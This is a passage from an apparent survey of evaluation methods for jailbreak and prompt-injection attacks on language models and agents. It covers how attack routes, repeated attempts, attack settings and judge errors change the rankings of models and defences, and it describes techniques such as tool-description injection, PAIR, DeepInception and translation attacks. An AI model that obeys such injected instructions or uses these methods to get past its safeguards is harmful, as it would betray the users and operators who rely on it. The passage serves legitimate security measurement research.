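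The origin of the prompts may explain part of this. Luo and Han generated three of their five DSN prompts with Llama 2. Two of the five prompts for GCG, another attack that did slightly better on Llama 2, also came from that model. A static attack is often an adaptive attack on some other system, and the comparison is unfair to that system if it is one of the candidates.

The ranking of defences also changes with the family of attack. In *AlcaTRAz*, Reš, Kaška and colleagues (2026) compared their defence, which inserts punctuation into prompts, with three others on 33 models and 22 kinds of jailbreak. They scored each defence by how much it reduced harmful answers, minus any loss of quality on harmless questions. AlcaTRAz came first in 73.4% of model-attack combinations and RA-LLM, one of the other defences, in 23.5%. AlcaTRAz won on most models for 18 of the 22 kinds of jailbreak, and RA-LLM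 did so for the other four.

The winner changed in only four of 22 cases, which suggests a fairly stable ranking, but AlcaTRAz had an advantage. Reš and colleagues had tuned it on the same 22 kinds of attack, with the same model as judge, though with different harmful requests. They classify the four exceptions as optimisation-based attacks, a kind that an adaptive attacker would also be likely to use. They tested no adaptive attacks and claim no protection against them. The ranking also depends on including the scores for harmless questions. Llama Guard was far ahead on harmful answers alone, but it blocked so much that its score for harmless questions fell from 8.62 out of 10 to 1.10.

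Luo and Han also found no single best defence among the 15 they tested, so they recommended three combinations, which ranked in the same order when the target model changed. The combinations cut attack success by 97.4%, 94.6% and 86.7% on two older models, by 100%, 92.3% and 90.4% on GPT-5.4-mini, and by 96.3%, 96.1% and 84.8% on Gemini-3.1-flash-lite. The harmful goals were mostly new as well, but the five attacks were the same, and an attacker would change those first.

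Luo and Han chose these five attacks because they worked against undefended models, and they acknowledge that the choice may miss attacks aimed at a particular defence. If attacks are chosen separately for each defence, though, one can look worse simply because someone worked harder to break it. One way to avoid this is to keep the effort equal instead of the prompts. Nasr and colleagues did so on AgentDojo, running the same search with the same limit of 800 queries against every defence. A defence that this search is poorly suited to breaking will still look safer than it is, which is a reason to add human attackers. In the 29 shared scenarios, human attackers succeeded in all nine where the search had failed.

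## Testing prompt injection through a single route

Attackers can change where an attack enters a system (its route) as well as its wording. A test that covers only one route may rank models in the wrong order for an attacker who uses another.

Routes matter most for AI agents, language models that act through tools such as an email account or a web browser. Each tool's developer supplies a description, which the model reads before deciding whether to use the tool. When the model calls the tool, it receives an output, such as the text of an email. An attacker can plant a prompt injection in either the description or the output. Anyone who can email the user can get text into a tool's output, but changing a description usually requires control of the tool, for example by publishing a currency converter that companies install.

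Most tests use the output route, where the attacker's instructions are added to a tool's output. AgentDojo, the benchmark behind several results in the previous section, has four suites of tasks: banking, Slack, travel and workspace. Each case pairs a user's request, such as paying a bill, with an attacker's goal, such as sending money elsewhere. *Identify, Classify, Act* (2026) describes a standard run with 629 attacked cases. The agent does each task once without the attack and once with it, and a program checks whether the agent carried out the attacker's goal.

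### The same words in two places

In *The Surface You Test Is Not the Surface That Breaks*, Sakib, Haque and colleagues (2026) ran 13 models on AgentDojo with an attacker who controls one of the tools. The attacker warns that the tool will silently corrupt its results unless the assistant first completes a "synchronisation step", which is the attacker's goal. They put the same text in either the tool's output or its description, without changing the tasks, the other tools or the success check.

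The table gives each model's average attack success rate over the four suites. The last column averages the higher of the two routes' rates in each suite, so it can be higher than both of the other columns.

| Model | Tool output | Tool description | Worse route |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 0.0% | 29.4% | 29.4% |
| Gemini-3-Flash | 8.8% | 74.6% | 74.6% |
| Ministral-3B | 16.6% | 19.8% | 19.8% |
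| Mistral-Small | 32.0% | 33.7% | 40.7% |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 32.3% | 4.7% | 32.3% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 40.3% | 6.7% | 40.3% |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 42.3% | 30.5% | 42.3% |
| Qwen3-32B | 45.4% | 44.6% | 51.2% |
| Qwen3.5-Flash | 48.5% | 31.1% | 51.7% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 50.9% | 46.5% | 51.6% |
| GPT-4o | 53.3% | 27.2% | 54.7% |
| GPT-4.1 | 54.9% | 6.8% | 54.9% |
| Mistral-Large | 61.6% | 53.6% | 61.6% |

Of the 78 pairs of models, 35 change order between the output and description routes, an inversion rate of 44.9%. Kendall's tau is about 0.10, so the ranking on one route barely predicts the ranking on the other. Gemini-3-Flash goes from second safest to least safe, and GPT-4.1 from second least safe to third safest.

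Which route is more dangerous depends on the model. Averaged over all models, the scores are 37.5% for outputs and 31.5% for descriptions, but moving the injected text from the output to the description lowers GPT-4.1's score by 48 points and raises Gemini-3-Flash's by 66. By the gap condition, such unequal changes can reverse a ranking even when the average changes little.

The route also matters more than the kind of task. Within a single suite, changing the route reverses 50% of pairs on average. In the published scores for each suite, changing the suite but keeping the route reverses only about 20%. *The Vulnerability of LLM Rankers to Prompt Injection Attacks* (2026) found similar stability in models that rank search results. The models' attack success rates on two document collections with different subject matter had a correlation of 0.969.

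### Small errors in level, many changes in order

A company that tests only tool outputs underestimates the worse route by an average of 9.1 points across the 13 models, but the median is 1.4 points. Gemini-3-Flash, with an error of 65.8 points, and GPT-5.4, with 29.4, account for most of the average. The error is zero for five models because tool outputs are their worse route in every suite.

Comparing the 1.4 points with the 44.9% would be misleading, because they measure the output scores against different things. The 1.4 points is the distance from the output score to the score on the worse route. The 44.9% is the share of model pairs whose order changes between outputs and descriptions, and the median model's score differs by about 17 points between those two routes. GPT-4.1 has an underestimate of zero but is in nine of the 35 inversions, because it is much safer on the description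 route.

An attacker who can choose the route will not use descriptions against GPT-4.1, so the relevant comparison is between output scores and worse-route scores. Only 15 of the 78 pairs (19.2%) change order between the two, and Gemini-3-Flash is in 11 of them. For example, it beats Mistral-Large by 52.8 points on outputs, but the gap between its output and worse-route scores is 65.8 points, while Mistral-Large's is zero. Without Gemini-3-Flash, 4 of 66 pairs change order, and in three of those the models differ by less than half a point on one of the two scores. An output-only test therefore ranks most of these models well for such an attacker, but it seriously misranks Gemini-3-Flash, one of the two that look safest.

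The 44.9% matters to a company whose attackers can use only the route it didn't test. A company that writes all its own tools can reasonably rank models by their output scores. A company whose staff install tools from strangers should use each model's score on its worse route, which puts Ministral-3B first instead of GPT-5.4. Even these scores may be too low, since an attacker could put instructions in both routes at once.

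### Predicting a model's weaker route

Testing both routes on every new task takes twice as much work, so Sakib and colleagues checked whether earlier results could identify the riskier one. For each model, they found the route with the higher average attack success rate on three suites and used it to attack the fourth. It was the riskier route there in 76.9% of the 52 cases. Attacks through the chosen route succeeded 44.0% of the time, compared with 37.5% for attacks through outputs alone and 46.5% for attacks through whichever route was riskier in each case.

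The 76.9% accuracy is only about 12 percentage points better than always choosing outputs, which would have been right in about 65% of cases. With only 13 models, the 95% confidence interval runs from 59.6% to 92.3%. The method works for models with a consistent weakness, such as Gemini-3-Flash, but fails on all four suites for Qwen3-32B, whose weaker route varies.

Predictions from other developers' models had a success rate of 30.5%, worse than testing outputs alone. Sakib and colleagues did better by trying five cases from the new task on both routes and using the riskier route for the rest. This reached 44.1%, about the same as with three full suites of earlier results.

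### Defences that cover one route

The choice of route can also change how defences rank. Sakib and colleagues tested three defences on the banking suite with three models. One repeats the user's request to keep the model on its real task, another, Spotlighting, marks off text that comes from tools, and the third, the tool filter, withholds tools from the model based on their descriptions.

| Defence | Tool output | Tool description | Ordinary tasks completed |
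|---|---|---|---|
| None | 18.1% | 51.1% | 64.6% |
| Repeating the request | 10.4% | 54.6% | 72.9% |
| Spotlighting | 17.4% | 53.9% | 68.8% |
| Tool filter | 0.0% | 0.0% | 27.1% |

The tool filter ranks first on both routes, but the order of the other three rows reverses. Their description scores are within 3.5 points of each other, which could easily be chance, so the results don't show that repeating the request makes matters worse. Repeating the request has a 7.7-point benefit on outputs, but the results give a company no reason to expect that benefit to extend to descriptions. With the tool filter, the agent completes far fewer ordinary tasks because it lacks the tools it needs.

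Completion rates can also mislead. *Indirect Prompt Injections* (2025) found AgentDojo cases in which the attack overwrites information that the user's task depends on. If the attacker's text replaces the contents of a bill, the agent can't pay the bill even if it resists the attack.

### One wording and some close pairs

Ten of the 35 inversions between outputs and descriptions involve models less than 5 points apart on at least one route. A model's average can have a standard error of 3 or 4 points, so these inversions may be due to chance. But in 18 of the 35, the two models differ by more than 10 points on both routes. Sakib and colleagues give a 95% confidence interval of 39.7% to 52.6% for the inversion rate, and a wider one of 33.3% to 57.7% in their appendix.

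They also tested five models on 403 cases per route and the other eight on 175, so some comparisons mix different sets of tasks. This does not seem to explain the result, because 16 of the 38 pairs of models with equal numbers of cases (42%) still change order.

Using a single wording is a more serious limit. The text is worded as a "pre-execution requirement". That makes more sense in a tool's description, which the model reads before using the tool, than in its output, which the model reads afterwards. An adaptive attacker would rewrite the text for each route. Sakib and colleagues removed parts of the text one at a time and found that it still worked, but only on the description route and on models already vulnerable there. They did not test whether the models would rank in the same order under other wordings.

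Other evidence suggests that the ranking might not hold. *Injection-Execution Dissociation* (2026) tested whether a document could make agents save a planted entry to memory, and found that changing only the document's wording reversed the order of two models. When the document looked like a compliance memo, GPT-4o never saved the entry and GPT-5.1 did so 47.5% of the time. When it looked like a technical proposal, GPT-4o always saved the entry and GPT-5.1 never did.

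The route through which a model is more vulnerable can also depend on the rest of the set-up. Sakib and colleagues repeated their comparison outside AgentDojo with four models, four simple scenarios and 160 runs. Gemini-3-Flash was again more vulnerable to injections in descriptions, and GPT-4.1 to injections in outputs. But Llama-3.3-70B, which had been much safer on descriptions in AgentDojo, followed injected instructions 75% of the time when they were in descriptions and 25% when they were in outputs.

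### Agreement across benchmarks and competitions

Outputs and descriptions are two of many routes for prompt injection. *Understanding and Mitigating Cross-Session Attacks via Persistent Artifacts in Agent Skill Composition* (2026) tested skill packages, which add instructions, code and other files to an agent. Hiding the attack in code worked best overall, but hiding it in the written instructions worked best against GPT-5.4 and Sonnet 4.6.

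Chang, Nikolić and colleagues (2026), in *The Devil is in the Context*, classified attacks by nine properties, such as whether the user can see the text and whether the system trusts its source. Most of the nine benchmarks they examined cover only a small part of the possible range. Together, they still leave 13% of the possible pairs of categories untested. Two benchmarks can therefore rank the same models differently without either being wrong.

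An overall score also depends on how many cases use each route. *LivePI* (Zhao, Bhaskar and Dobriban, 2026) tested five models in an agent with real email, chat and file access. Attacks succeeded in 10.7% to 29.6% of the 169 cases, depending on the model. All 15 group-chat attacks succeeded against every model, so a test of group chat alone could not have ranked the models. Without those cases, the lowest and highest rates are about 2% and 23%, a much larger relative difference.

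Agents differ in how much hostile text they encounter, which may also affect how they rank. *INFUSE* (Nguyen, Guo and colleagues, 2026) tested 19 models on long computing tasks, with attacks in places such as file names, settings and terminal output. Attack success rates ranged from 3.2% to 41.9%, and models that took more steps on ordinary tasks tended to have higher rates (correlation about 0.50). The paper therefore reports the task, the step limit and the software around the model alongside each score.

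*Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (2025) reports on a public competition with 22 models. Attempts to make agents take prohibited actions succeeded 4.2% of the time when the attacker wrote to the agent directly and 36.8% when the attacker's text came through outside material. A test that used only direct messages would greatly understate the risk, but these averages don't show whether it would also change the order of the models.

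A later competition comes closer to testing whether two evaluations rank models in the same order. In *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?*, Dziemian, Lin and colleagues (2026) analysed about 272,000 attempts by 464 people to attack 13 models. They then turned the competition into a fixed benchmark by replaying 2,679 successful attacks against every model. The order was largely the same, with Claude models the safest family in both, followed by Grok 4 and the GPT models. The least safe model changed, however. In the competition it was Gemini 2.5 Pro by a wide margin, with 8.5% of attacks succeeding. In the replay, 45% of attacks succeeded against Gemini 2.5 Pro, compared with 53% against Qwen3 VL and 51% against Nova 1 Premier.

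The replayed attacks came from the same competition, which partly explains this agreement. The results also depend on which model the attacks were taken from. Attacks that had succeeded against Claude Opus 4.5, the safest model, worked on the other models 44% to 81% of the time, while none of those taken from Qwen3 VL worked on Claude Opus 4.5. A benchmark made only from attacks on weak models could therefore produce success rates near 0% for all the strong models, making them impossible to rank.

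The ranking of developers may last longer than the ranking of particular models. Schneier on Security's *Anthropic’s Opus 5 Is Better at Resisting Prompt Injection* (2026) quotes results for newer models. An attacker with 15 attempts succeeded 2.0% of the time against Claude Opus 5 and 16.5% of the time against Muse Spark, the best model from another developer. Anthropic, which makes Claude, reported these figures itself.

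*Insights into AI Agent Security from a Large-Scale Red-Teaming Competition* recommends using such comparisons to inform people's choice of model. It comes from CAISI, a US government centre that helped analyse the data from Dziemian and colleagues' competition. The comparisons are most useful to people whose attackers have the same access as the competition's participants, who could plant text in emails, files and web pages but could not alter a tool's description. The competition included none of the models in Sakib and colleagues' study, so it can't show which of that study's two rankings is closer to what skilled human attackers would find.

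## How the number of attempts changes the order

An attacker who fails can usually try again. Language models choose their words partly at random, so a model may refuse a request nine times and answer the same wording on the tenth. Nguyen, Menon and colleagues (2026), in *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks*, sent 50 harmful requests to Llama 2, an older open model, without any jailbreak. When they sent each request once, none succeeded. When they sent each one 100 times at an ordinary level of randomness, a model judge found at least one harmful answer for half of them. A rough check by hand put the figure at about 42%.

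ASR@1 is the share of harmful requests on which a single attempt succeeds, and ASR@N is the share on which at least one of N attempts succeeds. If one attempt at a request succeeds with probability *p*, and the attempts are independent, the chance of at least one success is:

1 − (1 − *p*)^N

ASR@N is the average of this chance over all requests. ASR@1 is the average of *p* itself, so it doesn't measure how *p* varies between requests. This variation can change the order of two systems.

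Suppose system A gives a harmful answer 20% of the time on half the requests and never on the rest. System B gives one 5% of the time on every request.

| Attempts per request | System A | System B | Safer system |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 5% | B |
| 5 | 34% | 23% | B |
| 10 | 45% | 40% | B |
| 13 | 47% | 49% | A |
| 100 | 50% | 99.4% | A |

B looks twice as safe as A on one attempt. But A refuses half of the requests however many times an attacker tries, so its score levels off at 50%, while a persistent attacker eventually gets B to answer almost all of them. Going from one attempt to a hundred raises A's score by 40 points and B's by about 94. That difference of about 54 points far exceeds B's initial 5-point lead, so A ranks as safer at a hundred attempts.

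### When the order cannot change

If an attack is more likely to succeed against one system than the other on every request, the first system has the higher ASR@N at any number of attempts, because the formula rises with *p* whatever N is. The same requests don't have to be hardest on both systems. If a tester sorts each system's requests from hardest to easiest and one system has the higher *p* at every position, more attempts can't reverse the order. A and B don't meet this condition because A's hardest requests are harder than B's and its easiest ones are easier.

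The guarantee assumes independent attempts. *EvalSafetyGap* (2026), a survey of problems in safety testing, notes that near-copies of one prompt, independent random variations and attacks that learn from each failure produce different curves. A hundred near-copies may be little more likely to succeed than a single attempt.

How the tester counts successes also matters. *The Great Pretender* (2026) uses the opposite rule, counting a request only if every attempt at it succeeds, so scores fall as the number of attempts rises. With two attempts, A scores 2% and B 0.25%, and B stays ahead at any number of attempts. This rule suits questions about how reliably an attack works, but someone who needs a poison recipe once needs only one success.

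### Predicting a thousand attempts from a hundred

Making 1,000 attempts at every request is expensive. Feng, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling*, developed a method called SABER that predicts the result from fewer. It assumes that the success chances of the different requests follow a Beta distribution, a flexible family of curves for numbers between 0 and 1. Two numbers, α and β, set the shape of the curve, and its average is α/(α + β). For large N:

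ASR@N ≈ 1 − [Γ(α + β)/Γ(β)] × N^(−α)

Γ is the gamma function, which extends factorials to numbers that aren't whole. The part in square brackets does not depend on N, so α alone sets how fast the score rises. Making ten times as many attempts divides the share of unbroken requests by 10^α, which is about 1.4 if α is 0.16 and 6.5 if α is 0.81. The theorem shows that a larger α means a faster rise, though one sentence in the paper has this reversed. A small α means that many requests have a success chance close to zero.

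To use SABER, a tester attacks each request 100 times, counts the successes and finds the α and β that make those counts most likely. The prediction for 1,000 attempts is then:

1 − ASR@1000 ≈ (1 − ASR@100) × (100/1000)^α

If attacks succeed on 75% of requests within 100 attempts and α is 0.37, the share of unbroken requests falls from 25% to 11% between 100 and 1,000 attempts, a factor of about 2.3. The predicted ASR@1000 is therefore 89%.

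The naive method puts each request's observed success rate into the formula for N attempts as if it were the true *p*. This underestimates the risk from requests that never succeed in the trial. A request with a true success rate of 0.5% has a 61% chance of never succeeding in 100 attempts. The naive method then estimates its *p* as zero, although the chance of at least one success in 1,000 attempts is 99%.

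Feng and colleagues compared the methods on 159 requests from HarmBench, a standard collection, using three attacks, two models and two judges. They made 10,000 attempts at each request to establish the true scores. SABER predicted ASR@1000 from samples of 100 attempts with an average error of 1.66 points, compared with 12.04 for the naive method.

The naive predictions still rank the candidates well. Of the 18 pairs in the published results that differ only in the attack or only in the model, the naive method orders all 18 correctly and SABER orders 16. The true scores in the two pairs that SABER reverses are only 0.6 and 1.1 points apart, so these reversals are no reason to prefer the naive method. A tester who needed only the order at 1,000 attempts could have used either method.

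The Beta curve doesn't always fit. In *Depth, Not Breadth* (2026), a single curve could not describe the results because some requests succeeded on nearly every attempt while many never succeeded in 100. Adding a share of requests with a success chance of exactly zero, an extension that Feng and colleagues also derive, did not fix the problem. If some requests really can never succeed, ASR@N levels off below 100%, as it does for system A, and the order after very many attempts depends on how many requests each system never answers.

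Biroli (2026) argues in *Escaping Alignment* that no fixed α describes the rise. In tests of two Qwen models with up to 10,000 attempts per request, the share of unbroken requests fell faster and faster. A statistical model that allows for this acceleration predicted the share to within a factor of about 1.2, while the Beta model was off by factors of about 1.7 and 2. According to Biroli, a system whose requests vary widely in difficulty tends to be weaker against few attempts but safer against many. The experiments don't show which Qwen model is safer, because the attack adds random noise to the prompt inside the model and Biroli set the amount of noise separately for each one.

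### Two reversals on HarmBench

Two of the attacks that Feng and colleagues tested on OpenAI's GPT-4.1-mini switch order as the number of attempts increases. ADV-LLM is a language model trained to write strings of text that attackers add to a request. Text augmentation randomly scrambles letters and changes capitalization. With one attempt, ADV-LLM succeeds about 27% of the time and text augmentation about 15%, according to the fitted curves. By 15 attempts, text augmentation is ahead, and at 1,000 it leads by 92.6% to 75.2%. ADV-LLM tends to work either very often or hardly ever on a given request, while text augmentation has a modest chance of working on many more requests.

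The same formula applies to one attack on two models as to two attacks on one model, and the same results include a reversal of this kind. Under text augmentation and the HarmBench judge, the fitted curves imply that one attempt succeeds about 15% of the time on GPT-4.1-mini and 5% on Llama-3.1-8B, which makes Llama look nearly three times as safe. The curves cross at about 50 attempts. At 1,000 attempts, the measured success rates are 92.6% for GPT-4.1-mini and 97.6% for Llama, so Llama is less safe at that number of attempts.

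This reversal is the only one among the six comparisons of the two models (three attacks, each with two judges), and it depends on about eight of the 159 requests. With the other judge, GPT-4.1-mini still scores 0.6 points higher at 1,000 attempts. Repeated attempts also give a judge more chances to misclassify a harmless answer as harmful, which could affect two models differently.

Eight of the twelve scores at 1,000 attempts are above 90%, and six are above 97%. Large tests with scores this close to 100% leave little room for differences to show, much as weak tests do with scores near 0%. Jailbreak-R1, the third attack, scores 99.97% on GPT-4.1-mini and 98.66% on Llama under the HarmBench judge, a difference of about two requests.

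Evaluators can avoid the ceiling by reporting how many attempts an attacker needs to reach a fixed score. On Llama, with the HarmBench judge, text augmentation needs 484 attempts per request to reach 95% and Jailbreak-R1 needs 320, although their scores at 1,000 attempts are only about one point apart. The order can still depend on the target score, because when two methods' curves cross, one may need fewer attempts to reach 50% and the other fewer to reach 95%.

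### Safeguards and models that keep their order

The most direct evidence on interventions comes from unlearning, and it is reassuring about the order. In *Leak@k*, Reisizadeh, Ruan and colleagues (2025) tested methods that try to make language models forget particular texts or dangerous knowledge. Most tests of such methods use greedy decoding, in which the model always picks the most likely next token and so gives the same answer every time. Reisizadeh and colleagues instead let the model answer each question *k* times and scored the answer that leaked most.

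In one example, the models had to forget a news story about the 666 bus to Hel, in Poland, being renumbered 669. Under greedy decoding, none of three unlearned models gave the new number. When each answered 64 times, all three gave it at least once. A model retrained without the story also produced 669 in one of its 64 answers, presumably by a lucky guess, so some of the leakage at high *k* may not come from memory.

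Leakage rose sharply with *k* in almost all settings. But across almost all the benchmarks and methods, changing *k* and the randomness did not change the ranking, which also matched the ranking under greedy decoding. A test with one answer per question therefore greatly understated the leakage but mostly identified the better method.

The paper summarises each method's curve with two numbers, the leakage from one answer (L₁) and a growth rate γ:

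leakage after *k* answers = 1 − (1 − L₁) × k^(−γ)

This has the same form as SABER's prediction, with γ in place of α. Two methods can change order only if the one that leaks less at first has the larger γ, so the order is fixed when γ is the same for every method. For instance, a method with L₁ = 5% and γ = 0.3 would reach 73% after 64 answers, while one with L₁ = 10% and γ = 0.1 would reach only 41%. The stable rankings suggest that such combinations were uncommon among the methods tested.

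Published prompt-injection results also show success rates rising sharply with more attempts while the order of the models stays the same. In the figures that Schneier on Security quotes, going from one attempt to 15 raises the success rate from 0.2% to 2.0% for Claude Opus 5 and from 0.5% to 5.5% for Opus 4.8. Both rates rise about tenfold, which is close to the case where every strong score is the same multiple of its weak score.

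The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* reports on a benchmark by the security firm Gray Swan. Attacks on Opus 4.5 succeeded 4.7% of the time with one attempt, 33.6% with ten and 63% with 100. If every attack scenario had the same 4.7% chance, 100 independent attempts would succeed at least once 99% of the time. The much lower figure of 63% suggests some scenarios are far harder than others, as with system A. Opus 4.5 still did better than rivals such as Gemini 3 Pro and GPT-5.1, whose rates went as high as 92%.

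### Comparisons with unequal attempts

All these comparisons give each candidate the same number of attempts, but many published comparisons don't. Chouldechova and colleagues examined a study in which Generation Exploitation scored 89% against Llama 2 and an older attack, GCG, scored 31%. Generation Exploitation varies the settings that control a model's randomness. It sampled eight answers at each of 49 settings, which gave it 392 attempts per request. GCG searched for a string to add to each request, but then got only one answer. A request that succeeds only 1% of the time has a 98% chance of succeeding at least once in 392 attempts, so the two scores can't show which method is better.

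Chouldechova and colleagues sent plain harmful requests to Llama 2 50 times each, at a high level of randomness, and reached an attack success rate of 83%. In an earlier study of 17 jailbreaks, which allowed about 50 attempts for each, the best jailbreak scored 88% on the same model and requests. The two studies used different judges, so the figures are not exactly comparable, but much of the jailbreak's apparent success may come from repeated attempts.

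The same experiments show how a one-attempt score can miss a change in risk. The one-attempt rate stayed near 20% at all but the highest levels of randomness, while the rate over 49 attempts rose as randomness increased. Many requests became less likely to succeed on a single attempt. Others went from almost no chance to a small one, which is enough for someone who can try 49 times.

Nguyen and colleagues reversed the order of two attacks on Vicuna, another open model, by changing the number of attempts. DeepInception, which hides the request in layers of fiction, scored 32% with one answer per request, while an attack that repeatedly rewrites the request scored 64% with up to 25. When both were allowed at most five answers, DeepInception scored 66% and the rewriting attack 16%. The change also reduced the rewriting attack's starting points from five to one, so the number of answers may not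 explain the whole reversal. Even with the same limit on answers, the two attacks needed different amounts of computation, because the rewriting attack also uses the model to rewrite its prompts.

Nguyen and colleagues recommend plotting success against the number of attempts. *EvalSafetyGap* adds that testers should choose the numbers of attempts beforehand, because someone who has seen the curve can pick the point that suits them. According to VentureBeat, Anthropic's report on Opus 4.8 gives prompt-injection results for 1, 10 and 100 attempts, OpenAI's report on GPT-5.5 gives a single score, and Google publishes no such test for Gemini 3. A customer can't use these documents to rank the three companies' models against a persistent attacker.

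### Many settings of one attack

An attacker can also change an attack's settings between attempts. Maple, Kumar and Tapwal (2026), in *Single-Configuration Attack Success Rate Is Not Enough*, propose that researchers report results over all the settings they try, using two extra measures. Union coverage is the share of requests on which at least one setting succeeds. The variant sensitivity measure shows how far the best setting is from typical:

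(best ASR − average ASR)/best ASR

In PAIR, one language model repeatedly revises a prompt to persuade another. The tests of PAIR used three styles of persuasion and up to three rounds. Bijection learning teaches the model a letter-substitution code and then sends the request in that code. It was tested with 36 settings. Each test used 100 HarmBench requests.

| Attack and model | Average setting | Best setting | Union coverage |
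|---|---|---|---|
| PAIR, Mistral-7B | 39.7% | 69% | 88% |
| PAIR, Qwen3-0.6B | 51.6% | 75% | 93% |
| Bijection, Llama-3.1-8B | 2.7% | 17% | 43% |
| Bijection, Qwen3-0.6B | 7.1% | 52% | 85% |
| Bijection, Mistral-7B | 15.9% | 81% | 100% |

The best setting misses 18 to 33 points of the union coverage, but all three columns rank the models in the same order within each attack. The order of Mistral and Qwen depends on the attack, with Mistral safer under PAIR and Qwen safer under bijection learning.

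A single badly chosen setting can also mislead. When the code left 18 of the 26 letters unchanged, Llama looked less safe than Qwen in five of six tests, by 2 to 5 points, although it was much safer across all settings. Those scores were all below 10%, so chance may explain some of the differences. The best settings for all three models left all 26 letters unchanged, so the requests weren't in code.

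Union coverage also has a weakness, because testing 36 settings takes at least 36 attempts. Repeating the best setting 36 times might have produced some of the same extra successes. Maple and colleagues did not run that comparison, so their results can't separate the benefit of varied settings from the benefit of more attempts. For the same reason, union coverage is not comparable between a safeguard tested with 36 settings and one tested with nine.

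## Errors by the judge that decides whether an attack succeeded

A judge's errors can make every score wrong without changing the ranking, provided its error rates are the same for every system. If the error rates differ between systems, a safer system can appear more dangerous than a riskier one.

### From error rates to a measured score

The true positive rate (TPR) and false positive rate (FPR) from the privacy tests also apply to judges, as the shares of harmful and harmless answers that a judge flags. Suppose a fraction α of a system's answers are really harmful. The judge correctly flags TPR × α of all answers and wrongly flags FPR × (1 − α). For one attempt per request, Chouldechova and colleagues therefore give the expected score as:

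expected ASR = TPR × α + FPR × (1 − α)

This equals FPR + (TPR − FPR) × α, a straight line that rises with α as long as TPR is larger than FPR. If the judge has the same TPR and FPR on every system, the same line converts each true rate into a measured one, so the measured rates rank the systems correctly apart from sampling error. For example, a judge with a TPR of 90% and an FPR of 20% turns true rates of 5%, 15% and 30% into measured rates of 23.5%, 30.5% and 41%.

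The judge's errors also bring the scores closer together. A judge with a true positive rate of 60% and a false positive rate of 40% shrinks a true difference of 10 percentage points to 2. If the scores are otherwise equally noisy, a tester needs about 25 times as many prompts to detect the difference.

### Equal accuracy, unequal errors

A judge can be equally accurate on two systems and still rank them wrongly. Chouldechova and colleagues give an example in which two equally safe systems get different scores. The error rates below follow from their other figures.

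| | System X | System Y |
|---|---|---|
| True success rate | 50% | 50% |
| Judge's TPR | 90% | 76% |
| Judge's FPR | 30% | 16% |
| Judge's accuracy | 80% | 80% |
| Measured success rate | 60% | 46% |

The judge overcounts successful attacks on X and undercounts them on Y. If Y's true attack success rate were 70%, its measured rate would be 58%, so Y would still look slightly safer than X even though its true rate would be 20 points higher.

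Judges used in real evaluations have made more errors on some models than on others. Chouldechova and colleagues cite a study in which a rule-based judge and a GPT-4 judge both often mistook one of Claude 2.1's safe behaviours for a harmful answer, but rarely made this mistake with other models. In the earlier comparison of o1 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, the automated judge overstated Claude's failure rate by more than twice as many percentage points as o1's.

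Safeguards can also make a judge's errors unequal. A keyword judge, for example, counts the filter's empty messages as successful attacks. Circuit Breakers, one of the defences that Nasr and colleagues broke, poses the same problem because it trains a model to respond to unsafe content with gibberish.

A judge can also correctly label a response as compliant when the request was never harmful. Chouldechova and colleagues reviewed a published set of 160 "harmful" prompts and found that one asks for tips on using adult dating apps. Of the ten prompts about political activities, they thought answering one would clearly violate OpenAI's policy, seven were borderline, and two were clearly acceptable. On such prompts, a model that helps with legitimate questions scores worse than one that refuses everything.

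### Eight attacks under three judges

Nguyen and colleagues tested eight attacks on three models with 50 harmful requests and scored the results in three ways. Keyword matching counts an attack as successful if the answer contains none of the refusal phrases on a list. A classifier trained on people's preferences between pairs of answers gives each answer a risk score. A language model, Qwen3-30B, judges the answers using a rubric.

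The rubric comes from *A StrongREJECT for Empty Jailbreaks* (2024). It asks whether the model refused, and how convincing and how specific the answer is, each on a scale from 1 to 5. An answer with no specific, useful information counts as a refusal. The score is zero for a refusal and otherwise:

(convincingness + specificity − 2)/8

An answer rated 3 for convincingness and 4 for specificity scores 0.625, and Nguyen and colleagues counted any score above 0.5 as a success. The table averages each attack's success rate over the three models.

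| Attack | What it does | Keywords | Classifier | Rubric |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low-resource languages | Translates the request into languages such as Zulu or Hmong | 96.0% | 62.7% | 2.7% |
| PAIR | Has another model revise the prompt | 91.3% | 46.0% | 20.7% |
| Rewriting | Has the target model reword the request | 88.0% | 15.3% | 22.7% |
| DeepInception | Hides the request in layers of fiction | 66.0% | 0.0% | 37.3% |
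| GCG | Adds a string found by automated search | 66.0% | 21.3% | 26.7% |
| AutoDAN | Breeds new prompts from the most successful ones | 63.3% | 6.7% | 36.7% |
| PAP | Uses persuasion techniques | 62.0% | 6.7% | 52.7% |
| ICA | Starts with examples of harmful questions and answers | 14.0% | 1.3% | 15.3% |

Translation ranks first under keyword matching and last under the rubric. Nguyen and colleagues read the 50 final answers from one model and found that 31 only translated the request back into English. Such answers contain no refusal phrase, but they don't help the attacker. Switching from keyword matching to the rubric reverses the order of 20 of the 27 untied pairs of attacks, an inversion rate of 74%. Six of the seven pairs that keep their order involve ICA, which is weak under both judges.

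No judge is consistently stricter than the others. The classifier gives translation a far higher score than the rubric does, but it gives DeepInception zero. The judges also chose differently among multiple answers to the same request, which may explain some of the disagreement.

The models, by contrast, keep the same order under all three judges. These figures average each model's results over the eight attacks.

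| Model | Keywords | Classifier | Rubric |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vicuna | 87% | 28% | 47% |
| Qwen3 | 74% | 18% | 23% |
| Llama 2 | 45% | 15% | 10% |

Nguyen and colleagues don't explain this difference, but a likely reason is that the attacks change the style of the answers. Translation produces many echoed requests, and keyword matching misjudges nearly all of them. In the first table, that error falls entirely on one attack. In the second, every model faced the same eight attacks, so each model's average contains a similar mix of misjudged answers. The rubric scores are 35 to 50 points below the keyword scores for all three models, while for the attacks the difference ranges from a drop of 93 points to a rise of 1 point. The attacks are therefore much more likely than the models to change rank under the gap condition.

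With PAIR alone, Llama 2 ranks as the least safe model under the classifier, at 60%, but as the safest under the rubric, at 8%. A developer who tests with a single attack can't dilute this kind of error by averaging over other attacks.

Three models are also too few to show that model rankings generally stay the same when the judge changes. Three models can be ranked in only six orders, so a second judge that ranked them at random would match the first judge's order one time in six. With the classifier as judge, Qwen3 and Llama 2 differ by 12 successes out of 400 each, which could easily be chance. Nguyen and colleagues had no human labels to check the judges against and did not repeat the full experiment.

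### More models and some defences

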